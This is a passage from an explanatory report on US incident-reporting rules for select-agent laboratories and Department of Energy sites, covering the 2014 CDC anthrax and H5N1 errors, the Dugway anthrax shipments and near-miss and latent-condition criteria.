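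The laboratory must notify CDC or APHIS "immediately" by telephone, fax or email, but the rules do not define "immediately" in hours. Under the human-pathogen rule, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, notice of a theft or loss must identify the agent and strain, estimate the quantity and when it disappeared, give the building and room, and list the law enforcement agencies the laboratory has told or will tell. Notice of a release must also cover how long the release lasted, whether the agent stayed in the building, how many people it may have reached, what hazard it poses and what the laboratory has done about it. Neither list includes the cause, which a nuclear plant must explain in its written report.

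APHIS/CDC Form 3, which follows within seven days, asks for the date and time of the incident and the date of the immediate notification (APHIS and CDC's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*), so officials can see how long the laboratory waited to report it. The form has separate sections for releases, losses and thefts. A 2004 version from APHIS and CDC already set the same deadlines.

The duty to report missing material even after it is recovered makes sense because many pathogens can be grown. Someone could take a drop from a vial to grow a culture and then return the vial, and a recount of the freezer would show no vials missing.

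These duties also apply to laboratories that have not registered to hold select agents. A hospital laboratory, for example, might find a listed bacterium in a blood sample from a patient with an undiagnosed fever. It can do this diagnostic work without registering, but it must report the finding and then destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered laboratory or register itself. If staff handled the sample on an open bench without suitable protection, the laboratory must also report a release.

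### A missing vial, a torn glove and a leak

Suppose a registered laboratory works with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a listed bacterium that causes melioidosis, a serious infection. A technician counts 39 vials in a freezer that should hold 40. The records don't explain the difference, so the laboratory notifies CDC and the police. Four days later, a colleague finds a note showing that he destroyed the vial in the spring and forgot to update the inventory. The laboratory must still submit Form 3, even though the vial is now accounted for.

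It is less clear how long she could have searched before the laboratory had to call. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident response* requires a laboratory's emergency plan to cover inventory discrepancies as well as theft, loss and release, which suggests that a discrepancy is not automatically a loss. A quick recount and records check would probably be acceptable, but a week of searching would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to report "immediately".

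In the second case, a researcher working with the same bacterium tears a glove. If the tear exposes skin that may have touched contaminated liquid, the laboratory must report an occupational exposure, even if she washes at once and stays well. If she is wearing two pairs and only the outer glove tears, the laboratory must judge whether skin contact could reasonably be anticipated.

In January 2024, CDC proposed to remove most of this judgement. The definitions in its *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) would have counted as a release any breach in protective equipment "in the presence of" a select agent, and any failure of containment equipment or biosafety procedures if an escape could reasonably be anticipated. The agencies did not adopt these definitions that December. APHIS limited its final rule to removing agents from the list, and the CDC (2024) final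 rule left the other proposals to "a separate regulatory action". Whether a breach of the outer glove is a release therefore remains a matter of judgement.

In the third case, a tube cracks in a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed, and the sealed cup around the tube catches the liquid. If the technician opens the cup inside a ventilated safety cabinet, there is probably nothing to report, because the bacteria have not passed the primary barriers and nobody has been near them unprotected. The trigger is the pathogen's escape past the primary barrier, so if the cup also leaks and liquid reaches the laboratory floor, the laboratory must report a release, even if the room's filters and sealed doors keep everything inside. This differs from the nuclear rules, under which a plant with a working backup may not have to report the failure of one generator.

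The select-agent sections on theft, loss and release are also narrower than the nuclear rules because they have no equivalent of the nuclear triggers for a weakened barrier. Suppose the cabinet's fan had been faulty for a month, but nobody had opened a tube in the cabinet during that time. The fault would be a latent condition that an inspector might find, but the laboratory would not have to report it under these sections. If people had used the cabinet, the laboratory would have to consider whether they had been exposed.

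### Nine losses and 273 releases

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of release, nine of loss and none of theft. It knew of no illness, death or spread to the community from the releases. One lost agent turned up after the laboratory had notified the FBI. The programme attributed the other eight losses to poor records, including cases where staff had used or destroyed material without updating the inventory. The missing vial in the invented example is therefore a fairly typical loss.

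Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the release reports, and the 230 registered laboratories submitted 83. The programme agreed that 42 releases posed little or no risk of exposure, which suggests that some laboratories report doubtful cases. The other 231 involved occupational exposure, and laboratories provided checks or treatment, such as blood tests or antibiotics, to 945 people. Of these, 876 were at unregistered laboratories, probably because people in a registered laboratory usually know which pathogen they are handling, whereas hospital staff may learn only after several of them have worked with the sample.

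The figures are good evidence that reporting does not depend on illness, but much weaker evidence of how safe laboratories are. The programme does not publish how many hours people spent working with each agent, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from the report. The count also depends on how alert the staff are, as it does at nuclear plants. The absence of thefts means only that nobody reported one, and a theft that leaves the number of vials unchanged might never be discovered. The illness count, also zero, includes only infections that someone recognised and connected with a reported release.

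The programme also says that since 2003, select-agent work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public. This does not exclude workers who fell ill and recovered, as happened in a well-known case at Texas A&M University.

### What happened at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker at the university helped clean a chamber that researchers used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*, bacteria that cause the feverish disease brucellosis. She became ill, and doctors diagnosed brucellosis that April. The infection clearly resulted from occupational exposure to a select agent, but the university did not report it to CDC until April 2007.

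The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, uncovered the case through a Texas public-records request to the university. Further documents showed that three other workers had raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those results either. They were less conclusive than the brucellosis case, because an antibody test can show that someone was exposed to a bacterium but not where, and livestock also carry *C. burnetii*. None of the three workers fell ill.

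CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work in April 2007 and suspended all its select-agent research at the end of June. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The suspension may have been the heavier penalty for a research institution, because it also stopped projects that had never had an accident.

The brucellosis case might never have entered the federal figures if the Sunshine Project had not asked, because the people who knew about it worked for the institution that would be penalised. Staff and the public can now report concerns confidentially to the inspectors general of the two departments, but the Federal Select Agent Program has recorded no more than five such reports in any year since 2015.

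### What the public can read

The campaigners could not have obtained a report of the infection from CDC, even if the university had filed one, because the 2002 Act bars federal agencies from disclosing notifications of theft, loss or release under the Freedom of Information Act. The ban also covers registration records that would show which laboratory holds which agent. It did not cover the university's own records, which the campaigners could request under state law.

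By law, Congress receives a report every year on the number and nature of notifications (Federal Select Agent Program, *Report to Congress*, 2021). These summaries have become public through requests. For one requester, CDC (2017) found 38 pages covering 2003 to 2015 and released them in full or in part. The programme has also published annual reports since 2016, which give causes and totals without naming the laboratories. These reports take time to appear. The release date for the 2024 figures was September 2025, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

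A nuclear engineer can look up another plant's report and find the model of the pump that failed, but a biosafety officer can't look up another laboratory's release report in this way. Secrecy about thefts and the locations of dangerous pathogens is easy to justify, since a thief could use a list of laboratories that hold anthrax. Withholding an account of how a centrifuge cup leaked is harder to justify, provided the agency removes the laboratory's name.

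### Pathogens that are not on the list

The rules cover only agents and toxins on the government's list. At the end of 2024 the list included Ebola virus, the original SARS coronavirus and hybrids of it with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. It did not include ordinary SARS-CoV-2 or the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. A laboratory that spills either one does not have to report it under these rules, but other rules may require a report. For example, institutions that accept funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with recombinant DNA must report significant accidents in that work to NIH. The select-agent programme can exclude weakened strains of listed agents, and small amounts of some toxins are exempt.

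Pathogens can also be removed from the list. The three listed *Brucella* species were removed on 16 January 2025, along with African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks crops. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) records 44 comments in favour of removing all three *Brucella* species. Supporters argued that the bacteria made poor weapons and that the rules were hindering work on vaccines for livestock and wildlife.

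One earlier commenter warned CDC that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures if *Brucella* came off the list, and said it was the infection that clinical laboratories most often reported among their own staff. CDC agreed that a small dose can infect, but replied that brucellosis rarely kills or spreads between people and that doctors can readily recognise and treat it. *Brucella* is probably a poor choice for a terrorist, but the list was the reason hospitals had to report accidents with it. If the Texas A&M infection happened today, the university would not have to report it under the select-agent rules. It would still have to report the possible Q fever exposures, because *Coxiella burnetii* remains listed.

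The change will also make the annual figures harder to compare. In 2024 the three species accounted for 229 of the 817 identifications from human specimens reported to CDC. The programme does not report releases by agent, but if many of the hospital exposures involved *Brucella*, the 2025 count could fall sharply without any improvement in safety.

Two more recent initiatives leave the existing reporting triggers in place. A May 2025 presidential order on biological research called for a new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more infectious or deadly, and for public information about such projects. That information would show what work is under way but would not disclose accidents.

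Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a notice published on 8 September, describes at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. Some belonged to researchers who had left, and others had labels with obsolete names. Laboratories have been reporting these discoveries on Form 3, but CDC and APHIS propose a separate Form 6 for them. The proposal would also require anyone who finds an unregistered agent to report it immediately. Comments are due by 9 November 2026. The duty to report losses does not cover every forgotten vial, because a laboratory cannot notice that a vial is missing if its inventory never included it.

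## The 2014 CDC anthrax exposure and the 2015 Dugway shipments

A laboratory can know where a vial is and still be wrong about what is in it. Researchers often inactivate a pathogen before studying it, which means killing it while preserving the features they need. The select-agent rules do not apply to the dead material, which can then be sent to laboratories with fewer precautions. In 2014 CDC discovered that anthrax bacteria its staff had treated as dead might be alive. A year later the Army learned that it had been shipping live anthrax as dead for more than a decade.

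### A door that would not open

CDC regulates laboratories and also runs its own. On 5 June 2014, a scientist in its bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta prepared samples of eight select agents, including anthrax, to test a faster way of identifying bacteria. The scientist worked at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. After treating the bacteria with chemicals, the scientist put some of each sample on plates where any survivors should grow. Nothing had grown after a day, so the scientist concluded the samples were sterile and moved them to level 2 laboratories, which are not meant for pathogens as dangerous as anthrax.

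CDC (2014) traced the procedure to colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax bacteria form spores, which are much harder to kill. The colleagues had also recommended checking the plates after two days instead of one. CDC was not sure that a second day would have helped, because the chemicals could have slowed the growth of any surviving bacteria.

The scientist meant to steam-sterilise the plates in an autoclave and discard them after the first day, but had trouble opening the autoclave door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a second scientist took them out and found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the error if the first scientist had discarded the plates as planned.

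The bacteria on that plate had undergone a much shorter treatment than the samples that left the laboratory, so their growth did not prove that those samples contained live bacteria. In later tests, the longer treatment killed all but a few of the spores in a concentrated sample. CDC concluded that staff exposure was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

The laboratory immediately told the select-agent programme, but working out who might have been exposed took longer. Staff sometimes followed colleagues through locked doors without swiping their own cards, so the entry records were incomplete. The first public count, on 19 June, was about 75 people, according to news reports collected in KFF Health News' *CDC Says Scientists May Have Been Exposed To Anthrax*. CDC then narrowed the group and advised 29 people who might have inhaled spores to keep taking antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's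 *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach*. As of 10 July, CDC believed nobody had fallen ill.

Some staff had wanted to verify more of the facts before announcing the problem widely. As a result, scientists who worked near the affected laboratories first learned of it when they saw colleagues closing and decontaminating rooms. CDC later concluded that it should have told people sooner, even with incomplete information.

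The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent vials of anthrax DNA to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private laboratory, believing they contained no live bacteria. Livermore tested its vials and found some. The CDC laboratory then introduced new checks for DNA shipments and required its head scientist to sign off on them. The 2014 experiment used proteins, so staff did not apply these procedures. CDC said the main cause in 2014 was that no senior scientist had reviewed a written plan for the experiment. A reviewer might have noticed that a harmless strain of anthrax would have worked just as well.

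### Forty-seven days to reach the director

While CDC was finishing its anthrax report, its leadership learned of another mistake. On 17 January 2014, a scientist in CDC's influenza division had grown two bird flu viruses in the same laboratory: H9N2, which causes mild disease in poultry, and H5N1, a select agent that can kill both poultry and people. Some H5N1 had gotten into the H9N2 culture.

CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) attributed the cross-contamination mainly to a scientist who did not follow good practice and a team that had no approved written procedure. Keeping the two viruses properly apart would have taken at least 90 minutes, but entry records showed that the scientist left the laboratory suite 51 minutes after opening the freezer, including time to shower and change. The scientist had kept no notes and could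 not remember the details six months later.

On 12 March CDC sent some of the contaminated culture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Athens, Georgia, whose researchers gave it to chickens. The chickens died, which H9N2 did not explain. The researchers found H5N1 in the sample and told the CDC team on 23 May. The team leader had the finding confirmed that day but told neither the supervisors nor a second CDC team working with the same culture. A month later the second team asked about strange results, and the team leader informed the branch chief. The division director heard on 2 July. CDC's senior leadership and the select-agent programme did not hear until 9 July, 47 days after the message from Georgia. *CDC director kept in the dark after deadly avian flu strain* quotes the director, Tom Frieden, telling reporters that he had learned of it "less than 48 hours ago".

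The team leader had thought there was no "release" to report because both laboratories had kept the virus in the containment that H5N1 requires. The official guidance partly supported this view, since it did not list an unauthorised transfer as a kind of release. CDC blamed both the guidance and poor professional judgement. Even so, a select agent had travelled by commercial courier with a permit for a milder virus, and the second team had handled it for a month without knowing what it was.

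No one is known to have been exposed to H5N1. The laboratories were wrong about what the culture contained, but the mistake did not lead them to relax their precautions, because CDC handles all foreign bird flu viruses, mild or severe, at enhanced biosafety level 3. In the anthrax case, staff had moved the samples to lower containment because they believed the bacteria were dead.

### Death certificates at Dugway

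Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced dead anthrax in bulk for laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway's Life Sciences Division prepared 86 batches between 2004 and 2015. Staff irradiated the spores to kill them, tested each batch for live spores and issued a "death certificate" when they found none.

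On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that it had found a few live spores in a shipment. Dugway still had material from 33 of the batches. Staff retested it using a new CDC method and found live spores in 17 of the 33.

The Defense Department took several months to find everyone who had received live anthrax. In July it knew of 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reported that CDC then identified another 97 that had obtained material from those laboratories, bringing the total to 183. By December the Army counted 194, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The standard biosafety manual had no instruction to record where inactivated material was sent, and some laboratories kept no such records.

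Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) reported that officials had monitored 21 people, 15 of them Defense Department employees. None is known to have become infected. The Army called the shipments a serious breach of regulations but said they posed no risk to public health.

The Defense Department's review, published in July 2015, could not identify a single root cause. As quoted by Inside Defense, it found that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly" but that the protocols were deficient. The protocols did not ensure a high enough dose of radiation, a reliable test for surviving spores, or protection against fresh contamination. The review considered the test the key problem at Dugway. Some spores will probably survive irradiation from time to time, but the test should have caught them.

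Dugway tested only 5 per cent of each sample, the smallest share of any of the department's four anthrax laboratories. Suppose a batch contains *n* live spores, spread at random, and the laboratory tests a fraction *f* of it. Even if the test detects every live spore in the tested portion, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a batch contains ten live spores and the laboratory tests 5 per cent of it, the chance that the sample contains no live spores is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the batch would probably pass. Testing half the batch would reduce that chance to about one in a thousand, but would use up half the product. The real test was also less reliable than this calculation assumes, because spores damaged by radiation can take longer to grow than the test allows.

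The Army's investigation, completed in December, was more critical of the people involved. It found that staff had not always followed the rules, that managers had played down earlier mishaps in reports to their superiors, and that some employees had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents used to certify batches as dead. It named 12 people whom the Army should consider holding accountable. But it did not find that any of these failures had directly caused the shipments, or that better conduct would have prevented them, because too little was known about how to kill anthrax spores reliably.

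The July review was probably right that the protocols were inadequate, since they could have let live spores through even if everyone had followed them. Its finding that staff did follow them is more doubtful, given what the Army later learned about the certificates.

Dugway also had its own warnings. A senior official there told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that when a test found live spores, staff irradiated the batch again and retested it until it passed. The extra radiation would have killed more spores, but it did not explain why the usual dose had failed. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), this happened several times, yet nobody reviewed the methods until the company's discovery in May 2015.

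### A mistaken belief in a barrier

Dugway's staff did not report a theft, loss or release because they wrongly believed that no live anthrax had left the site. The rules exempted "non-viable" material, so Dugway could send it to laboratories that were not registered to hold select agents without reporting a release.

They had no clear duty to report the failed tests either. A batch that failed was still inside containment, so nothing had been lost or released. Unlike the nuclear rules, the select-agent rules did not require reports of a weakened barrier. Inspectors were also unlikely to notice the problem. The Army found that they came only every two to three years, usually with notice, and did not review the methods Dugway used to produce dead spores.

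The latent condition in both anthrax cases was a false belief that one barrier, inactivation, had worked. Such a belief can do more damage than an ordinary barrier failure because it may lead people to remove other barriers. If a glove tears in a level 3 laboratory, the safety cabinet and filtered air still offer some protection. But once staff decide that a sample is dead, they may stop using the cabinet, the room and the transfer paperwork together. Similarly, an AI developer might monitor a model less closely in a test environment that it wrongly believed was isolated.

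This weakens defence in depth. The flu virus, by contrast, stayed contained because the precautions did not depend on the culture being pure. Treating dead anthrax as if it were alive would be similarly safe but would defeat much of the purpose of inactivating it.

The reporting period can't start until someone discovers the mistake. CDC staff discovered the anthrax error because of a stuck door. In the other cases, including the 2006 shipment, the recipients found the mistake when they tested or used the material they received. In its 2014 report, CDC proposed that receiving laboratories confirm for themselves that material is dead.

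### Incidents the programme could not find

GAO asked the Federal Select Agent Program how many incidents of incomplete inactivation had occurred from 2003 through 2015. The programme knew of 10. GAO searched the programme's database and found 11 more, which the programme confirmed.

The laboratories had reported these 11 incidents, but Form 3 had no question about whether inactivation had failed. Officials could not easily search for such cases, so they did not know how common the failures were or what caused them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had the same problem with its own form. It told GAO that it knew of no such incidents with recombinant pathogens, but GAO then found four among the reports NIH had received. All four were also among the 21 in the select-agent programme's database.

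Just over half of the 21 incidents took place at federal laboratories, and eight involved anthrax. Agency officials said none had caused an infection. In one case, a university failed to kill a batch of *Burkholderia pseudomallei* because its heating equipment had not reached the right temperature. Staff moved the samples out of containment without testing them because they had done the procedure "thousands of times" and it had always worked. In another case, CDC scientists mixed up two sets of Ebola samples in December 2014 and sent the live ones to a laboratory with less protection.

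The true number of incidents is unknown. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services said a failure can go undetected if nobody tests the sample and nobody falls ill. GAO also found a failure involving the tuberculosis bacterium that only the laboratory had known about, because the bacterium is not a select agent. GAO could not estimate the risk of inactivating pathogens because nobody counts how often laboratories do it.

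GAO also criticised uneven enforcement. APHIS, which inspects CDC's laboratories, did not refer CDC's 2014 anthrax and Ebola incidents for further investigation, although CDC had referred incidents elsewhere that seemed no more serious to GAO. APHIS said it had seen no clear wrongdoing or persistent problem at CDC, but had not documented its decision. Before Dugway, the programme had required corrective action plans from one private and two academic laboratories after such incidents, but never from a federal one. The two departments that run the programme agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included revising the form and setting consistent enforcement criteria.

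### What the 2017 rule added

The Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services published new rules on inactivation in January 2017. The Agriculture Department's Federal Register notice also covered incident response and record-keeping. The department's rule took effect on 21 March, after a delay reported in Mondaq's *APHIS Delays Effective Date of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* (2017).

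Under the new rules, a laboratory can no longer treat a pathogen as exempt just because it believes the pathogen is dead. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins*, the laboratory must have used a validated procedure, meaning one that is scientifically sound and gives consistent results, and confirmed the result by testing for survivors (viability testing). The laboratory must keep written descriptions of the procedure and the test, the validation data, and a record of any investigation into a failure for three years.

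When a validated procedure fails, the laboratory's responsible official, who is accountable for compliance with the rules, must investigate. The Federal Select Agent Program says that the laboratory has to report the failure only if the official cannot establish the cause. Suppose a laboratory irradiates a batch of anthrax and then finds live spores in it. If the official discovers that the irradiator's turntable had stopped, the laboratory can repair it and record the investigation without notifying the programme. If the official finds no fault, the laboratory must notify the programme. If it has already sent live spores to a customer, the general duty to report a release applies, whatever the cause.

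The duty to report unexplained failures might have exposed the problem at Dugway much earlier. Its staff knew that batches sometimes failed, and scientists did not fully understand why anthrax spores survive radiation, so an honest investigation would often have left the failure unexplained. But a complacent laboratory could settle for a convenient explanation. Dugway's irradiator had a broken turntable and a broken motor at various times, and staff could have blamed these for failures that had another cause.

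The rule also leaves explained failures unreported to the programme, which limits what other laboratories can learn from them. Part 21 makes no such exception for defective nuclear parts. Several plants may have bought the same part, much as laboratories share methods. However, a failure caught inside containment means that the test worked, and reports of every broken turntable might make the important reports harder to find.

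### Whether validation is enough

Some experts consulted by GAO in 2016, while the rule was still a proposal, doubted that it would make laboratories rigorous enough. The proposal required validated procedures but did not specify how to validate them. The programme's guidance at the time let a laboratory rely on a published method if it followed the published conditions exactly, but the experts thought each laboratory should reproduce the method itself.

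In 2004, researchers reported that a commercial chemical mixture inactivated certain pathogens, and some high-containment laboratories began to use it. Other researchers later found that it failed to inactivate Ebola virus in 67 per cent of samples. At least one laboratory had a policy of using the mixture without testing for surviving pathogens. GAO briefed the programme, which warned laboratories in January 2016 not to use the mixture on select agents without proper validation.

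The requirement to confirm the result through viability testing addresses part of this criticism, since a laboratory can no longer rely on a journal article alone. But Dugway had also tested its batches, so the new rule is an improvement only if the tests are better than Dugway's. GAO found that laboratories tested anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent of a sample. More testing also has drawbacks, since tuberculosis bacteria take weeks to grow and, for some pathogens, researchers can check for survivors only by infecting animals.

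The Army, by contrast, objected that the standard was too strict. A single live spore was enough to bring a laboratory under the rules, and no one can prove that a batch has none without using up the whole batch. The Army called the standard "statistically unattainable" and said it was holding back research. It wanted regulators to define how a laboratory should show that a pathogen is dead, and to consider exempting quantities too small to infect anyone.

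The 2017 rule partly meets the first request, because it relies on a procedure and a test instead of absolute proof. The second is harder to justify. To know that a batch contained less than an infectious dose, Dugway would have had to count the surviving spores, but its tests had failed to detect any. An exemption for small amounts also makes less sense for bacteria than for toxins, because bacteria multiply.

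Dugway's other problems required changes in management as well as in the rules. The Army's investigation led to 35 recommendations. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reported that the Defense Department said it had carried out 18 of them by March 2018 and was working on the other 17. The department had not yet developed a way to measure whether the changes were working.

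## Near misses and latent conditions at Department of Energy sites

Dugway's staff had no clear duty to report failed tests while the spores stayed inside containment. By contrast, the Department of Energy has required the companies that run its nuclear weapons plants and research laboratories to report weakened safety systems, mistakes in safety analyses, and incidents in which only luck prevented an injury.

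### The order and its revision

The main rules are in the Department of Energy's Order 232.2A, *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017). The order defines an "occurrence" as an event or condition that harms or may harm people, property, the environment or the Department's mission. The order binds contractors through their contracts, which must include its requirements.

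The Department has since overhauled many of its orders. In August 2025 it approved a shorter reporting order for facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy. On 13 August 2026, the Department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced updated directives for its laboratories, plants and sites. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) puts the number revised or cancelled at about 58. A contract list at Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, marks Order 232.2A as removed on 18 August.

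One laboratory's contract doesn't show whether the Department cancelled the order everywhere or replaced it. A contractor's duties under a cancelled order also last until its contract is changed. Some form of reporting evidently continues, since the *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), approved that same month, requires the Department's safety office to analyse occurrence reports.

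### Ten groups and three levels

The 2017 order sorted occurrences into ten groups and gave each criterion a level of High, Low or Informational. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Operational emergencies | A declared alert | High |
| Personnel safety and health | An unexpected shock from a live circuit | High |
| Nuclear safety basis | A breach of a nuclear facility's technical safety requirements | High |
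| Facility status | A safety system that could not do its job when it had to be operable | Low |
| Environmental | Extensive damage to a protected wetland | High |
| Contamination and radiation control | Radioactive material missing for more than 24 hours | High or Low, depending on the amount |
| Nuclear explosive safety | A breach of the rule that two people must be present | Low |
| Packaging and transportation | A safety-significant defect in a certified container, found after its first use | Low |
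| Noncompliance notifications | A written notice of noncompliance from an outside regulator | Informational |
| Management concerns and issues | A near miss to an injury | Informational |

If an event met several criteria, the contractor had to list them all and use the highest level. Security events went through other channels unless they also met one of these criteria.

Contractors had two hours from discovery to classify an occurrence. Discovery meant the moment facility staff became aware of the problem, not when someone decided it was reportable. The level assigned set the remaining deadlines, which ran from classification.

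| Level | Notice to the Department's representative | Written report | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 hours | 2 business days, with a final report within 60 calendar days | The final report had to include the causes and corrective actions identified |
| Low | 2 hours | 10 business days | Under the site's own procedures |
| Informational | Close of the next business day | 10 business days | Under the site's own procedures |

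The Department's representative, who monitored the facility, had 14 days to approve or reject a final High report. After a rejection, the contractor had 21 days to submit a new version or explain the delay. All the reporting deadlines had some flexibility because they allowed for "as soon thereafter as reasonably possible".

An occurrence could be categorized as High even if it hurt no one. If the generator with the closed air valve had been at a Department nuclear facility with the same three-day limit in its technical safety requirements, running the facility for three weeks without the generator would have breached those requirements. The contractor would have had to notify the Department within four hours of finding out. A commercial plant with a working second generator could have sent the NRC a written report up to 60 days later, without a telephone call.

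The order was closer to the NRC's rules where a backup was available. It did not treat the temporary loss of one component as a degraded safety system if redundant equipment still worked and the facility stayed within its approved safety basis. The order was stricter than the NRC about late equipment tests. It required an Informational report even if the equipment then passed, whereas the NRC has exempted such cases since revising its rules in 2000.

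### Near misses that no barrier stopped

The 2017 order defined a near miss more narrowly than the term's usual meaning. Something unexpected or unintended had to have physically happened, and no barrier could have prevented a reportable injury. In the order's words, "happenstance was the main reason" nobody suffered one.

The order defined a barrier as a physical or administrative control that separates a person from a hazard. Its examples included protective equipment, procedures, supervision and warning devices.

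In a hypothetical case, a heavy spanner falls ten metres from a scaffold and lands where a worker was standing a moment before she stepped away to answer her phone. The event is a near miss under the order because the spanner could easily have fractured her shoulder, which is a reportable injury, and only the phone call prevented it. The event would not have qualified if she had been standing behind a rope that marked off the area below the scaffold, or if the spanner had struck her hard hat and left her unhurt, because a barrier would have protected her. But if the spanner missed her by luck, it would not matter that she was wearing a hard hat, because the hat did not prevent the injury.

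This test kept trivial events out of the system, but it also excluded cases in which only one barrier remained. The crew might have forgotten to tether the spanner and to rope off the area, leaving only the hard hat as protection. Other sites could learn as much from those two failures as from the case with the phone call. The test also excluded latent conditions. If an inspector found the area unroped before anything fell, the contractor would have needed another criterion to report it, because nothing had physically happened.

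Near misses also ranked at the lowest level, Informational, and the Department's programme offices could let sites keep Informational reports in their own systems. If the spanner had broken the worker's shoulder, the occurrence would have ranked at least Low, and the Department would have heard within four hours. Because it did not, the Department might not have heard until the next business day, and other sites might not have heard at all, even though the danger was the same.

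The order treated electricity and other sources of hazardous energy differently. Failing to follow a procedure for isolating a live circuit was a Low occurrence if it could have exposed a worker, even when nobody touched the circuit.

### Counting controls against a chain reaction

The order counted barriers more strictly for nuclear criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Too much plutonium in one place can accidentally start such a reaction, and the radiation can kill people nearby. Facilities rely on documented controls, such as limiting the amount of plutonium in a sealed workstation and banning water from it, because water makes a chain reaction easier to start.

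Suppose a worker exceeds the plutonium limit, so that adding water could start a chain reaction, and only one documented control remains to prevent it. The order classified this as a High occurrence even though no accident had happened. It also classified an event as High if no documented control was available and only something undocumented, such as a worker's habit of leaving water bottles outside, had prevented an accident.

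A criticality accident can injure several people at once, which probably justifies the difference from the spanner case. Criticality specialists have also already written down which controls they rely on, so a contractor can count those controls more easily than it can decide whether a shouted warning at a scaffold was a barrier.

### When the safety analysis may be wrong

A nuclear facility's documented safety analysis describes the accidents that could happen there and the controls needed against them. In another invented case, the analysis for a waste store includes a calculation of how bad a fire could be, based on the assumption that each drum contains only a small amount of flammable material. An engineer finds old shipping records suggesting that some drums contain more. She does not know whether the records are right, or whether the sprinklers could put out a larger fire. The Department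 calls this situation a potential inadequacy of the safety analysis.

The response comes from the Department's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830. As that rule stood when the 2017 order took effect, the contractor had to

- put the facility in a safe condition or keep it in one, for example by stopping all movement of drums,
- notify the Department,
- determine whether there was an unreviewed safety question, and promptly report the result, and
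- send the Department an evaluation of the situation's safety before lifting the restrictions.

The store would therefore stay under interim limits while engineers checked the drums, and the contractor could not lift those limits without notice, even if it was satisfied with the results.

Under the definition reproduced in the 2017 order, an unreviewed safety question exists if an accident or equipment malfunction covered by the analysis could be more likely or have worse consequences, if a different type could occur, or if a margin of safety could be reduced. One also exists if the analysis "may not be bounding" (may not cover the worst case) or may be inadequate in some other way. The extra material could make a fire worse, so the determination for the drums would be positive. The words "could" and "may" set a low threshold, so a positive determination would not mean that the store was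 dangerous, and the sprinklers might still be adequate.

Under the order, a positive determination that revealed an existing inadequacy was a Low occurrence, but there was no separate criterion for a potential inadequacy before the determination. The Department would already know about the engineer's doubt from the notice under Part 830, but the occurrence report that other sites could read might follow only after the determination. That delay could matter if similar drums had gone to several sites.

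The NRC's closest criterion, the "unanalyzed condition", applies only if the condition significantly degraded safety, so a licensee may be able to study the equipment before reporting. The Department's procedure involves the overseer while the question is still open, which might also suit an AI developer whose safety analysis could be called into question. But it can interrupt work over a doubt that proves unfounded.

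### Minor events that count together

Some faults are too small to report individually but suggest a larger problem when they recur. The order let a facility's manager file an Informational report on "an event, condition, or series of events" that met no other criterion if managers considered it significant for safety or a concern for any site.

An earlier version of the order had a separate type of report for recurring events. EFCOG, a contractors' group, published a worksheet for deciding when to file one, *Categorizing Recurring Events and Conditions*. In its last step, the contractor was to consider a report if the events posed an unacceptable near-term risk of a serious event, made a more significant event more likely, or together might indicate a systemic problem. The 2017 order has no such report type, so the criterion for management concerns also had to cover recurring events.

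The clogged filters and reddish deposits at Davis-Besse would have fitted the "series of events" category well, but the staff did not connect them. A manager has to see a pattern before reporting it, and the order did not set a number of repetitions that would trigger a report even if no one had noticed a pattern.

Analysts who see reports from many sites may notice patterns that a manager at one site cannot. The 2026 order on operating experience gives this job to the Department's safety office. For the most significant events or trends, the Deputy Secretary can issue a notice that requires sites to act and the responsible officials to confirm the action in writing. Notices one level down also state required actions, although these are only recommendations for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department's nuclear weapons agency. Lower-level notices alert managers to a problem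 and let them decide what to do. The safety office is less likely to analyze occurrences that are recorded only in a site's own system.

### How consistently sites classify events

The Department recognised early that sites might interpret the same criteria differently. Its *Approved Interpretation Guidance for DOE M 232.1-1A*, written for an earlier manual, aimed at uniform interpretations because the Department needed consistent reporting to identify trends. The 30-page *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions on DOE O 232.2* (2013) offered its answers for facility staff's "consideration and judgment". The guidance does not measure how often sites classified similar events differently.

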